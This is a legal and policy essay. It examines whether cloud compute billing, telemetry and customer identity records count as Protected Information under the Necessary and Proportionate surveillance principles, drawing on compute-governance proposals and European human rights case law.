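# Whether compute usage records count as protected information under the Necessary and Proportionate principles

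## What are the Necessary and Proportionate principles, and what records does AI computing produce?

The Necessary and Proportionate Principles (in full, the International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance) are thirteen rules for governments that monitor what people do over electronic networks. Privacy organisations wrote them in 2012 and 2013, with phone records, email and web browsing in mind. Governments have since taken an interest in records that the text does not mention, which show who rents the specialised chips that train AI models, where those chips are, and what they were doing at a given time. The Principles protect one broad class of data, Protected Information, which is roughly any information about a person's communications that the public cannot easily access. No court, signatory or scholar appears to have addressed whether records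 about AI computing belong to that class, so any answer has to be reasoned from the text and the commentary that the privacy organisations published.

### Where the Principles came from

Work on the principles began in October 2012, when Privacy International, a London campaign group, brought more than 40 privacy and security experts together in Brussels. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, ran a second meeting in Brazil that December. Those two groups and Access (now Access Now) then led the drafting and took comments through an online consultation. *About the Principles*, which the coalition published under the name Necessary and Proportionate, gives this history.

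The drafters worried most about metadata, meaning information about a communication other than its content, such as who took part, when, where and for how long. The first version of the text, Necessary and Proportionate's *International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance* (2013), reports that authorities in the United Kingdom were making about 500,000 requests for communications metadata a year, under rules that let law enforcement agencies approve their own requests. It puts the South Korean figure for 2011–2012 at around 30 million a year, in addition to some 6 million requests for the identities of subscribers and people who had posted online.

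The coalition finished that version on 10 July 2013, a few weeks after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about the US National Security Agency. The timing helped, though the project was already eight months old. In September the groups launched the Principles in Geneva during a session of the UN Human Rights Council. According to EFF, Austria, Germany, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland hosted the side event where the launch took place. Access Now's *Surveillance and Human Rights Principles are launched at 24th Session* records that Navi Pillay, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, spoke on the panel before the launch.

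More than 400 organisations adopted the text, and problems with its wording emerged as they used it across many legal systems. A further consultation in spring 2014 led to the May 2014 version, Necessary and Proportionate's *The Principles* (2014). The coalition treats this version as authoritative and describes the changes as mostly superficial.

The Principles are not a treaty, and no state has ratified them. The coalition claims instead that human rights law already binds every state and that the Principles spell out what it requires in a digital setting. But Necessary and Proportionate's *Global Legal Analysis*, a commentary by EFF and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, concedes that international human rights bodies have not formally endorsed every approach it suggests. So a government can fall short of the Principles without breaking any binding rule. Still, campaigners and some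 officials use them to measure a state's surveillance practice against human rights law, as EFF's *Necessary and Proportionate* (2019) explains. By the commentary's count, 350,000 individuals have signed the Principles, and both the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights and President Obama's review group on intelligence have cited them.

The Principles impose duties on states. Necessary and Proportionate recognizes that companies also have a responsibility to respect privacy, but its thirteen principles do not cover that responsibility. They therefore do not bind a cloud company that keeps a customer's payment history for its own accounts, but they do bind a ministry that orders the company to hand the history over. They apply whatever the ministry's reason, because they cover surveillance for law enforcement, national security, intelligence or any other governmental function, so an AI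 regulator is not exempt. They also cover surveillance outside a state's own borders.

All thirteen concern Communications Surveillance, the coalition's term for state monitoring, collection, retention, analysis or use of information about people's communications. In the May 2014 text, cut down to a line each, they are:

1. Legality: a public law, clear enough for people to foresee its effects, must authorise any limit on their rights.
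2. Legitimate aim: only specified authorities may carry out surveillance, for a predominantly important legal interest and without discrimination.
3. Necessity: the state must prove that surveillance is the only means to its aim, or the means least likely to infringe human rights.
4. Adequacy: each instance of surveillance must be suited to the specific aim.
5. Proportionality: the state must first satisfy a judge that, among other things, a serious crime or specific threat is highly probable and the information sought would probably yield evidence of it.
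6. Competent judicial authority: the judge must be independent of the agency doing the surveillance and understand the technology.
7. Due process: procedures must be lawful and public, and approval after the fact is acceptable only where life is in imminent danger.
8. User notification: the state must tell people about a decision to surveil them in time for them to challenge it, unless a judge allows a delay.
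9. Transparency: states must publish figures on their requests and on the number of people affected, and must let providers publish theirs.
10. Public oversight: independent bodies with access to secret material must check what the state does.
11. Integrity of communications and systems: states must not compel providers or hardware makers to build in monitoring, to keep data purely for surveillance, or to identify users.
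12. Safeguards for international cooperation: where the laws of two states could apply, the more protective standard governs.
13. Safeguards against illegitimate access and right to effective remedy: states must criminalise illegal surveillance, exclude the evidence it produces and give victims redress.

### Compute and the records it leaves

"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers count it in operations, each a single multiplication or addition, and write the totals in powers of ten because they are so large. The operations run on AI accelerators, which are chips made for this kind of arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's H100. Several accelerators sit in one computer, called a node, and fast network links join nodes into a cluster. A training run is one continuous job in which a model learns from data on a set of these chips.

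Large clusters are expensive to build, so many AI developers rent hardware from companies called compute providers, usually as a cloud service. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest, and firms such as CoreWeave and Crusoe specialise in AI.

Providers keep records to bill accurately, catch fraud and find out why machines fail. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of what they hold. It draws on the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, and on interviews with people in the industry, and it sorts the data into five layers.

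| Layer | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access, device identifiers | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster-level data | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
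| Node-level data | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers did in 2024 | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload-level data | Code, training data, hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a model learns) | No | Not applicable |

The top layer includes more than its label suggests. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically also collect phone numbers, government identity documents, bank details, tax identifiers, login locations, and cookies showing which websites users visited earlier.

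By design, the provider normally does not see the bottom layer. It will not look at a customer's code or data without permission unless the cluster's health depends on it or the law compels it. Google makes the same distinction in the August 2023 privacy notice for its cloud business, which covers the collection of "Service Data" (account details, payments, configurations and usage) but not "Customer Data". However, Heim and colleagues warn in a footnote that some kinds of metadata could still expose details of the customer's data.

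The 2024 description of the fourth layer is out of date. CoreWeave's *Hardware observability* describes chip-level metrics from an NVIDIA monitoring tool that the company installs on all the servers in its managed service. Crusoe's *CMK Telemetry* describes readings from chips, memory and network that Crusoe, a rival, collects every 60 seconds and keeps for 30 days. Both companies present this monitoring as a convenience for customers, but CoreWeave runs the platform that stores the readings from its servers. In December 2025 CoreWeave announced a feature that examines a training job running across many machines and identifies the single chip slowing down the rest. This reveals much more about the job than a power meter does, though it still doesn't involve reading anyone's code.

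The chip maker may also hold a copy. NVIDIA now sells a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, in which a small program on each machine streams readings to a cloud service. A government seeking node-level data might then be able to request it from two companies.

Even without the lower layers, a provider can work out how much compute a customer could have used. The billing layer is enough:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved

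The last term must be assumed unless someone measures it. The result is also only an upper limit for any one job, since a customer may have split the time among several. Identifying the kind of job requires cluster-level or node-level data. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but they caution that this may not carry over to a commercial data centre because the test data came mostly from jobs the researchers had run themselves. A 5% error rate may also be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

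The five layers do not include the location of the chips. Location records are primarily about the hardware rather than its user, and governments have requested them separately. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' existence and location.

### Who wants the records, and why

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the three usual practical advantages of compute for a regulator, none of which algorithms share: training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, a state can deny people access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Of the 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms that Ansari reviews, using providers' existing billing and technical records is one of the few rated deployable today. However, one provider's records don't cover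 what a customer does with another provider or on its own machines.

Some laws already base obligations on the amount of computing used. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations and required providers to report foreign customers who crossed it, until the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari objects that such schemes rely on figures the developers report themselves. A regulator could check those figures against a provider's records. Heim and colleagues add that records would help investigators trace who built a system after it had caused harm.

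Export controls provide a more urgent motive. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on renting chips remotely, which it says is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator can hardly tell whether its data centre fits that description without finding out who its customers are and who owns them.

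Researchers who want AI development to slow down have proposed more detailed records. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any agreement to slow down needs audited accounts of what AI companies use their compute for, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026) sketch the database behind such accounts in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It would record each research job's owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. For each customer query, it would record an account key and, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement, the transcript of the exchange. The database would therefore include information from the fifth layer. The AI company would keep the database, a third-party auditor would check it, and the public would see only how total compute is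 divided among broad uses. A state that acted as the auditor would have access to far more information than a cloud provider's invoices contain.

### Two customers

Much depends on whose records they are, so this section uses the example of two hypothetical customers who both rent H100s. Heim and colleagues estimate that about 60,000 of these chips, running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, perform 10^26 operations. Each customer's total can be calculated in proportion to that figure.

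Customer A is a doctoral student who rents eight chips for three weeks and pays with a personal card. This is 4,032 chip-hours and about 3 × 10^21 operations, roughly a three-thousandth of the EU threshold. No current compute rule targets customers this small. The provider still holds the student's name, card details and billing address, which is probably a home address, as well as the time and IP address of each login. If it used Crusoe's settings, it would also collect about 30,000 readings of each chip metric, one per minute, and would still have all of them on the last day of the rental.

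Customer B, a company, trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. The run uses 21.6 million chip-hours and about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and about a sixth of the revoked American one. B is the kind of customer regulators have in mind. Its cluster would draw heavy, steady power for three months, with constant traffic among the nodes and little to the outside, which is close to the pattern Heim and colleagues expect of a large training run. With 30-day retention, the minute-by-minute readings from the first two months would be deleted by the end of the run, but the invoices would remain. Because the account belongs to a company, the people in its customer file are the employees who signed the contract, listed with their job titles, and the employees who log in.

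## What makes information "protected" under the Principles?

The student with eight rented chips and the company with 10,000 both leave records that the public never sees and a government might want. Whether the Principles protect those records depends on two definitions. Necessary and Proportionate defines Protected Information as information that "includes, reflects, arises from, or is about a person's communications" and that the general public cannot easily get. It defines communications separately, and much more broadly than most people would.

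### Taking the definition apart

The drafters listed four links between a record and a communication but explained none of them. In their ordinary meanings, the links go from closest to loosest. An email file includes a communication. A phone bill reflects the calls on it. A line in a web server's log arises from a communication, because the server writes it only when somebody requests a page. A note in a police file that two people speak every Sunday is about their communications, however the police found out. One link is enough, so the loosest sets the outer limit. In the legal analysis that Necessary and Proportionate published, EFF and ARTICLE 19 replace all four with "any information relating to a person's communications", so they probably thought the differences mattered little.

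Most of the breadth comes from the word "communications". In the May 2014 text, Necessary and Proportionate uses it for "activities, interactions, and transactions transmitted through electronic mediums". Its examples are content, the identity of the parties, location-tracking, IP addresses, time and duration, and identifiers of the equipment, and the words "include" and "such as" leave the list open. The list treats the length of a phone call as a communication in itself, though most people would call it a fact about a communication. Metadata therefore appears in both definitions, which leaves an official little room to argue that a timestamp is too remote from the conversation to count. The word "transactions" extends the definition to orders placed on a website, even if the buyer never exchanges a word with anybody.

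The word "transmitted" still excludes a conversation in a room or a purchase in cash. A machine that receives instructions over a network and then works alone for a month is a harder case, because only the instructions were transmitted. Equipment identifiers must belong to communication equipment that somebody used to communicate, such as a phone.

The July 2013 version of Necessary and Proportionate lists "location-tracking information including IP addresses" as a single example. The May 2014 version adds a comma after "location-tracking", which makes it a separate example from IP addresses. The coalition insists that the 2014 edits changed neither the effect nor the intention of the text, so it would be unwise to read much into the comma. Neither version specifies whose location is meant, or whether the location of an object would count.

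The last element is that the information must be "not readily available and easily accessible to the general public". Taken strictly, this exempts only information that is both. A file that anyone may read by travelling to a registry and paying a fee is available but not easily accessible, so it would still fall within the definition. The test is access by the general public, so a phone company's record remains non-public even if hundreds of its employees can look it up. Almost everything a company holds about its customers meets this element. Information that does not meet it may still be protected, because under the pervasive-monitoring clause, systematic monitoring can give otherwise unprotected information full protection.

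### Why the authors gave up the older categories

The Principles reject several distinctions that surveillance laws have used to decide how well to protect data. These laws have usually separated content from metadata, and both from subscriber data (the name and details of whoever owns an account). Some also distinguish messages in transit from stored ones, or papers in a person's home from records held by a company.

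In their legal analysis of the Principles, EFF and ARTICLE 19 trace the main distinction, between content and metadata, back to the post. Anyone who handles a letter can see the address, but only someone who opens it can read the message, so lawmakers treated the outside of the envelope as less private than the inside. The two groups accept that this was once a rough guide to how much a search would expose, but they argue that the facts have changed. An agency that intercepts an email gets the address and the message together. Companies also now store metadata digitally, so a single order can produce it in bulk, which no postal service could have done.

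Each record also contains more than it used to. When the European Court of Human Rights first heard a complaint about phone metering, in the early 1980s, the meter recorded the numbers a suspect called and how long the calls lasted. By 2014, according to the analysis, agencies were also seeking billing data, addresses, credit card details, the make and model of the phone, and the owner's movements. A web address, which some legal systems class as metadata, can reveal as much as the page itself. The two groups conclude that metadata can serve as a "proxy for content" and cite a court declaration by Edward Felten, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission.

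Subscriber data can link a person to a long trail of previously anonymous activity, even if it is only a name and address. Commentators on Necessary and Proportionate find nothing comparable in the age of letters. Subscriber data also had less protection in South Korea, where police needed a court's approval for communications records but companies could hand over subscriber data at their own discretion.

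The distinction that matters most for cloud computing comes from the American third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily share information with a business lose constitutional protection for it. The US Supreme Court applied this rule to dialled phone numbers in 1979. A cloud provider's records all concern dealings with the provider, so a definition based on the doctrine would exclude them all. Necessary and Proportionate instead quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote in 2012 that she would not assume that sharing information for a limited purpose removes its protection.

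The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights soon joined the critics of the content/metadata distinction. A 2014 report by the High Commissioner, which EFF quotes, found the distinction "not persuasive" because metadata in aggregate can give more insight into a person's behaviour and relationships than the content of a private message. Both aggregation and the kind of data matter to this argument. The critics' examples are mostly of phones and browsers, which follow one person through the day. These examples show that metadata can be as revealing as content, which is enough to discredit a rule that always gives it less protection, but they don't show that each item of metadata is revealing. The drafters wrote only that such information "might" expose someone's identity, health, associations or views, yet they demanded the highest legal protection for all of it.

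### A literal and a purposive reading

The definition can be read in two ways because of that jump from "might" to "all". The literal reading is that any non-public record arising from a person's electronic activity is Protected Information, however mundane. The purposive reading is that a record qualifies only if, alone or combined with others, it can reveal private facts about a person.

Both readings of the definition can draw on the same paragraph of Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis. There, EFF and ARTICLE 19 say they intend to keep the focus on "the capability of the information", alone or in combination, to reveal private facts about a person "or her correspondents". The next sentence calls the definition "singular and all-encompassing". "As such" links the two sentences, which suggests that the first gives the reason for the rule in the second. The purposive reading has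 to treat that reason as an extra condition, which the analysis never quite does.

The literal reading is also supported by the definition itself, which sets no condition about how revealing a record must be. The July 2013 preamble to Necessary and Proportionate describes communications metadata as information about a person's communications "or use of electronic devices", and a footnote lists "resources used" among the things metadata may show. Neither phrase was written about rented chips, and a footnote is weak evidence of a definition's scope, but both phrases show that the drafters were thinking about more than messages. The legal analysis adds that particular cases may need further levels of protection, depending on the intrusion. Context can therefore add to the protection the definition gives, and the analysis mentions no case in which context takes protection away.

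Supporters of the purposive reading can answer by pointing to the order of the original argument. The 2013 version of Necessary and Proportionate first described what data can reveal about people, then concluded, with the words "As a result", that such data should count as protected. The 2014 editors moved the definition to the front of the paragraph, where it appears to stand alone. If their edits did not change the intention, the definition still rests on the reasoning that used to precede it. EFF made a similar point on the Principles' first anniversary, writing that the effect on a person's privacy matters rather than the kind of data.

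A passage in Necessary and Proportionate also supports the purposive reading, but less than it seems to. The passage discusses whether information from surveillance "rises to the level of Protected Information" and names form, scope and duration as relevant, which suggests that not all such information qualifies from the start. But the definitions of Communications Surveillance and Protected Information share the same four links, and the second adds only that the information is not easily accessible to the public. Information can therefore be subject to surveillance and yet unprotected simply because it is public. The footnote to the passage fits this explanation, since its examples are journeys on public streets and public facts that a state has gathered into files. The whole passage is therefore consistent with the literal reading.

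A more serious problem with the literal reading is that it protects too much. Suppose a farmer owns a rain gauge that reports every hour over the mobile network. Its log arises from the farmer's electronic activity and the public can't see it, so a ministry that wanted the log for a drought map would be seeking Protected Information, with the same legal standing as the farmer's personal letters. A tax office would also be conducting Communications Surveillance whenever it opened a return filed online, because the drafters made no exception for information a person sends to the state. It is hard to believe that they intended this, since their examples come from phone calls, email, browsing and location data.

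Someone defending the literal reading could reply that a broad rule is bound to cover some rain gauges, and that accepting this is better than letting the agency that wants the data decide whether the data is sensitive. Seven organisations, including the Principles' lead drafters, gave the UN a reason to distrust such decisions in Privacy International's *Joint Submission to OHCHR Consultation in Connection with General Assembly Resolution 68/167* (2014). They said that transactional records that look innocuous can become extremely revealing when matched with other personal data. For example, if the farmer has to empty the gauge by hand, its log also shows which weeks nobody was at the farm.

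This is also the best objection to the purposive reading. The drafters abolished one way of sorting data, and a capability test appears to bring sorting back in another form. Under the older laws, a record's label determined its protection, so a list of phone numbers got less protection even when it exposed an affair or an illness. Unlike the older laws, a capability test would give that list more protection. But somebody has to apply the test, usually before seeing the data, and officials who want records have an interest in finding them harmless. The result can also change as analysis improves or as the state acquires another database to match against the records.

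The words "alone or when combined" prevent much of the damage, provided officials take them seriously. Nearly any record tied to a named individual can reveal something private when combined with enough others, so the two readings give the same answer for those records. They give different answers for records that nobody could connect to an individual, and for records that reveal only commercial or technical facts no matter how many a state collects. This disagreement is narrower than the two formulas suggest, but it matters here because some compute usage records are of these kinds.

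Neither reading is better in every case. For ordinary communications data, such as login times and IP addresses, the literal reading fits the wording of the Principles better, and the drafters' distrust of sorting gives it a sound rationale. When it is doubtful whether an event is a person's communication at all, the wording helps little, and the stated purpose is a better guide than a dictionary definition of "transactions". A record that qualifies on both readings has a firm claim to protection, while one that qualifies only on the literal reading has an arguable claim that a government could contest in good faith.

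When the customer is a company, a further difficulty is whether it counts as "a person" under the definition. The Principles do not say, and "her correspondents" suggests a human being. The May 2014 revision changed the notification principle from "individuals" to "those whose communications are being surveilled", which leaves room for organisations, though other principles still refer to individuals. Necessary and Proportionate's legal analysis relies on two cases brought by organisations to show that states owe duties to people outside their territory. In *Liberty and others v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights found that British monitoring had violated the privacy of two Irish NGOs. *Bosphorus v. Ireland*, which a Turkish company brought after Ireland impounded its aircraft, did not concern communications. Although the analysis cites *Liberty* for a different point, the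 case is decent support for the view that an organisation's communications can count. The purposive reading is harder for a company to satisfy, because a trade secret is not obviously a private fact about a person. Customer B's best argument on that reading would concern the employees who appear in its records.

### When record-keeping becomes surveillance

The Principles' duties arise when a state conducts Communications Surveillance, so a company can hold Protected Information for years without engaging them. In the May 2014 text, Necessary and Proportionate defines such surveillance to include monitoring, intercepting, preserving, retaining and accessing information, along with "similar actions". The definition covers past, present and future communications, so it includes an order to keep records of calls not yet made.

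A state can interfere with privacy without any person looking at the data. After the Snowden disclosures, British and American officials preferred the term "bulk collection", which their critics understood to imply that privacy suffers only when an official reads something. In the joint submission, Privacy International and its partners answered that the interference happens when a state collects, controls or takes custody of communications. They added that equipment that copies a message has already intercepted it, whether or not anyone reads it later. By the same logic, a regulator that ran customers' records through a classifier and looked only at the alerts would be surveilling every customer in the set.

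The Principles impose duties only on states, so a provider does not need to justify ordinary bookkeeping under them, such as keeping invoices to get paid. A state may still have to protect customers from a provider's abuses. The definition of Communications Surveillance does not specify who must be doing the monitoring, and in its thirteenth principle Necessary and Proportionate expressly refers to illegal surveillance by "public or private actors".

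A state conducts surveillance when it orders a provider to keep records the provider would have deleted, create new ones, or hand over a copy. Compelled retention counts even if no official ever asks to see the records. A voluntary handover also counts, because the state still obtains the information. EFF is concerned about discretionary cooperation by intermediaries, including hosting companies, and reads the Principles as forbidding such handovers without a judge's authorisation.

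*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud providers report each customer's total operations to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year, using their allocation logs and billing records. State surveillance begins only when the provider has to link those logs to customer identifiers and compile a file for the audit, because it is then collecting information on the state's behalf rather than just for its own business. Sending the file to a private auditor instead of BIS would reduce what officials see, but it would not undo the compelled collection. The proposal also envisages a platform on which providers share information, since a customer could otherwise split its work among several of them. A state that required or used such a platform would be combining previously separate records, which is the main worry behind the purposive reading.

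### A test for compute usage records

No published work appears to apply these definitions to compute usage records. The closest writing is more general. The Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, campaigners, investors and academics, describes chip-tracking mechanisms as "potentially intrusive" in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, warns that monitoring built into chips would spread beyond its original purpose and make it easy for governments to watch any computing they found inconvenient, but does not draw on the Principles. Ansari holds that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, which is a reason to decide carefully which records deserve protection but does not help identify them.

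Necessary and Proportionate does expect states to make such decisions in advance. Before a state adopts a new surveillance technique or expands an old one, it should find out whether the technique is likely to yield Protected Information, and should submit to scrutiny by judges or another democratic body. For compute usage records, the definitions reduce to five questions, in this order:

1. Does the record include, reflect, arise from or concern something that a person did over an electronic medium? If not, the Principles do not cover it.
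2. Can the general public easily obtain it? If not, it is Protected Information on the literal reading. If so, go to question 4.
3. Could it reveal private facts about an identifiable person, either alone or alongside other records that the state holds or could get? If so, it is Protected Information on both readings.
4. If the record is public, or reveals nothing private, would the monitoring be systematic or invasive enough to give it full protection anyway?
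5. Is a state collecting, keeping, obtaining or analysing the record, or making a company do so? If not, the record may still be Protected Information, but the state has no surveillance to justify.

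## Do cloud billing and customer records count?

A cloud provider's account file contains identity data, which show who the customer is (name, address, payment card, IP addresses, times of access), and usage data, which show what the customer rented (type of hardware, number of chips, hours). An invoice often contains both. Identity data are Protected Information on either reading of the definition, but usage data are a clear fit only on the literal reading.

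### Names, cards and IP addresses

Customer A, the student, opened an account by entering a name, a home address and a card number into a web form. That was a transaction over an electronic medium, and the public can't look up the resulting record, so the record counts as protected information under the literal reading. Necessary and Proportionate lists several of these items in its definition of communications, and adds subscriber and device information in a footnote on metadata.

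The purposive reading leads to the same conclusion. The card and address identify A and show where A lives. The IP addresses show roughly where A was at each login, which might be at the university in the afternoon, at home at two in the morning, and once at a hotel abroad. A ministry that got A's home IP address from a cloud provider could also match it against forum posts or downloads unrelated to AI.

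Customer B's file contains both public and non-public information. Anyone can find the company's name and registered office, and often its directors, in a public register, so those facts are not protected on their own. But no register shows that the company rents from this provider, or that one of its engineers logged in at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

### The telephone cases

Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights come closest to addressing this question, although both apply the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the Principles.

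In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), a man whom the police suspected of receiving stolen goods complained about telephone tapping and "metering", the recording of the numbers and times of his calls. The British government argued that metering interfered with nobody's rights because the Post Office, which then ran the telephone network, only recorded signals sent to itself as the supplier and never listened to a conversation.

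The Court agreed that a supplier may legitimately keep such records to charge its subscribers correctly or to look into complaints and abuse, and it distinguished this from interception. But the records included the numbers dialled, which the Court considered an integral element of a telephone call, so giving them to the police without the subscriber's consent interfered with his rights. It was also unlawful, because the Post Office released records voluntarily and no legal rules governed its discretion. Malone won this point even though the government maintained that the police had never had his line metered, because he belonged to a class of people who might be metered.

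*Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018) concerned the name behind an IP address. Swiss police noticed someone sharing child abuse images over a file-sharing network and passed the IP addresses to Slovenia. The Slovenian police then asked an internet provider, without a court order, who had been using one of the IP addresses at the time. The provider gave them the name and address of the subscriber, Benedik's father. The Court found a violation of the right to privacy. It reasoned that the police wanted the subscriber's details in order to identify the person behind online activity, so the details could not be treated as a neutral directory entry. It also found that Slovenian law offered almost no protection against arbitrary requests.

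*Benedik* is closely relevant to the identity data a cloud provider holds. The Slovenian police knew about the online activity but not the name of the person behind it. A cloud customer file contains the name, IP addresses and login times, so one request would give the state a name already matched to those records.

*Malone* gives less support for protecting usage data. In both cases, a supplier makes the record for billing, from signals sent to itself, and the state then wants it for something else. So a government can't remove an invoice's protection just because the provider needed it for its accounts. But a call record links two people, and a few months of them will show a caller's relatives, doctor and lover, whereas a compute invoice links a customer only to the provider, which everyone knew already. The Court singled out the numbers dialled, and a record of chip-hours contains nothing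 equivalent. The meter also printed times and durations, but the judgment leaves open whether those alone would have been enough. An electricity bill may be a better comparison for the usage lines of an invoice.

The Strasbourg court also sets a lower standard than the Principles do. The legal analysis by Necessary and Proportionate acknowledges that the Court has given communications data less protection than content, a ranking the Principles were meant to abolish.

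### What chips and hours reveal

Read literally, the principles probably protect usage data. A customer orders chips over a network, starts them with one command and stops them with another, so the hours on the invoice measure the time between two communications. The argument is weaker for a company that reserves a cluster for a fixed term by signing a contract in person, because it is billed for the whole term whether or not anyone sends a command.

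On the purposive reading, the answer depends on what an official could learn. Customer B's invoice lists 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. It doesn't give the speed of the chips or how hard they worked, so suppose a peak of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly twice the 1.7 × 10^25 that follows from Heim and colleagues' figures, which assume 34% utilisation and imply a peak speed of only about 6.3 × 10^14. An error of that size hardly matters to a regulator, because both results are above the EU threshold of 10^25. At the higher peak speed, B's total would fall below that threshold only if the chips averaged less than 13% of their peak. Even at 100%, it would reach 7.8 × 10^25, short of the revoked American threshold of 10^26. An official could therefore use the invoice to place B's total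 between the two thresholds without seeing any code.

A competitor would pay well for that information, but it is a trade secret, not a private fact about a person. B's usage data could meet the purposive test only indirectly, for instance if the company consisted only of its founder, so that its spending was effectively the founder's own.

Customer A's invoice is nearly useless for AI regulation, but it reveals more about a person. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, A's 4,032 chip-hours cost about $8,000, a strikingly large charge on a student's own card. The dates might coincide with a thesis deadline. A left the chips running day and night, so the hours reveal nothing about A's routine, but a customer who shut them down before bed would have given the provider a record of when they worked.

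So the more useful an invoice is to regulators, the less personal it tends to be. Either way, most of the privacy problem comes from the customer's name. A line reading "8 H100s, 21 days", with no account number, isn't about anyone in particular, and on the purposive reading it isn't protected unless someone can trace it to A. A line reading "10,000 H100s, 90 days" would be much easier to trace, because few customers rent on that scale, but the customer would be a company.

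### The American proposal of 2024

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed in January 2024 by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is the most detailed official attempt to obtain these records. It covers "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing resources on which customers run their own software. Its two purposes came from executive orders. One, issued in January 2021, called for identity checks to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers, and Executive Order 14110 added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

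| Records | About whom | Who would hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses used to reach or run the account | All customers, plus beneficial owners (people who control a customer or own at least 25% of it) | The provider |
| Evidence of identity, and how the provider checked it | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners | The provider, until two years after the account's last use or closure |
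| The same identity data, and the fact that a training run exists | Foreign customers training large models that could assist cyberattacks | The Commerce Department |

Nearly everything in the bottom row is identity data. The only usage information the department would have received automatically was that the run existed, though it asked the public what else providers should report. Chip counts and hours would still have mattered, because providers had to report runs they knew about or had reason to suspect, and they could hardly suspect a run without looking at what customers rented. The department was therefore asking for the data with the strongest claim to protection, while providers would have kept the usage data, whose claim is more arguable, and used it to decide whom to report.

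The proposal did include some privacy safeguards. The department dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it thought burdensome and unnecessary. Providers would have had to restrict access to staff who needed the records, and to set out how they would notify customers about disclosure. The department also asked whether providers should securely delete the data of customers who turned out to be American.

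Some commenters on an earlier draft of the rule had raised European and Californian data protection law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied briefly that the rule should be consistent with national and international obligations, either because the information was "not protected" or because an exemption covered its collection. It did not specify which explanation applied to which data. Under the Principles, the first explanation would fail for all of a private customer's identity data in the table.

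The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule by the end of 2026. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, lists the government as still processing the consultation that closed on 29 April 2024. Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training-run reports, was revoked in January 2025, while the identity checks rest on the 2021 order. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is a separate export control.

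### Does it matter that the provider already has the data?

A few months before the proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had argued that such a scheme need not reduce anyone's privacy. Know-your-customer rules come from banking, where a bank must establish who its clients are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim would apply them only to customers whose total computing operations pass a high threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4. Providers could work out each customer's total from billing records, so they would not need to look at code, data or even the system's internal readings. They would report to the government only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile.

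This is largely right about usage data, and the arithmetic for customer B supports it, but it is less convincing about identity data. The requirements Egan and Heim suggest include the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key personnel and every beneficial owner. They expect these details to be "readily attainable" because customer companies will have them on hand for their banks. Many cloud providers don't have them, though, and would have to start collecting them.

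Applying the suggested risk factors also means drawing conclusions about people. The factors include directors' current affiliations with research institutions in a "country of concern" and IP addresses that originate there. The Principles' drafters feared that metadata would expose associations and national origins, among other things. An export control officer may have good reason to want this information, but it is hard to call it technical billing data.

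*Malone* exposes another gap in the argument, because the Post Office already held its metering records legitimately. The interference came when it passed them to the police, who had not had them before. If a provider already holds a record, it will learn nothing new, which is a real advantage over a scheme that makes it inspect customers' code, but this doesn't affect what the state will learn.

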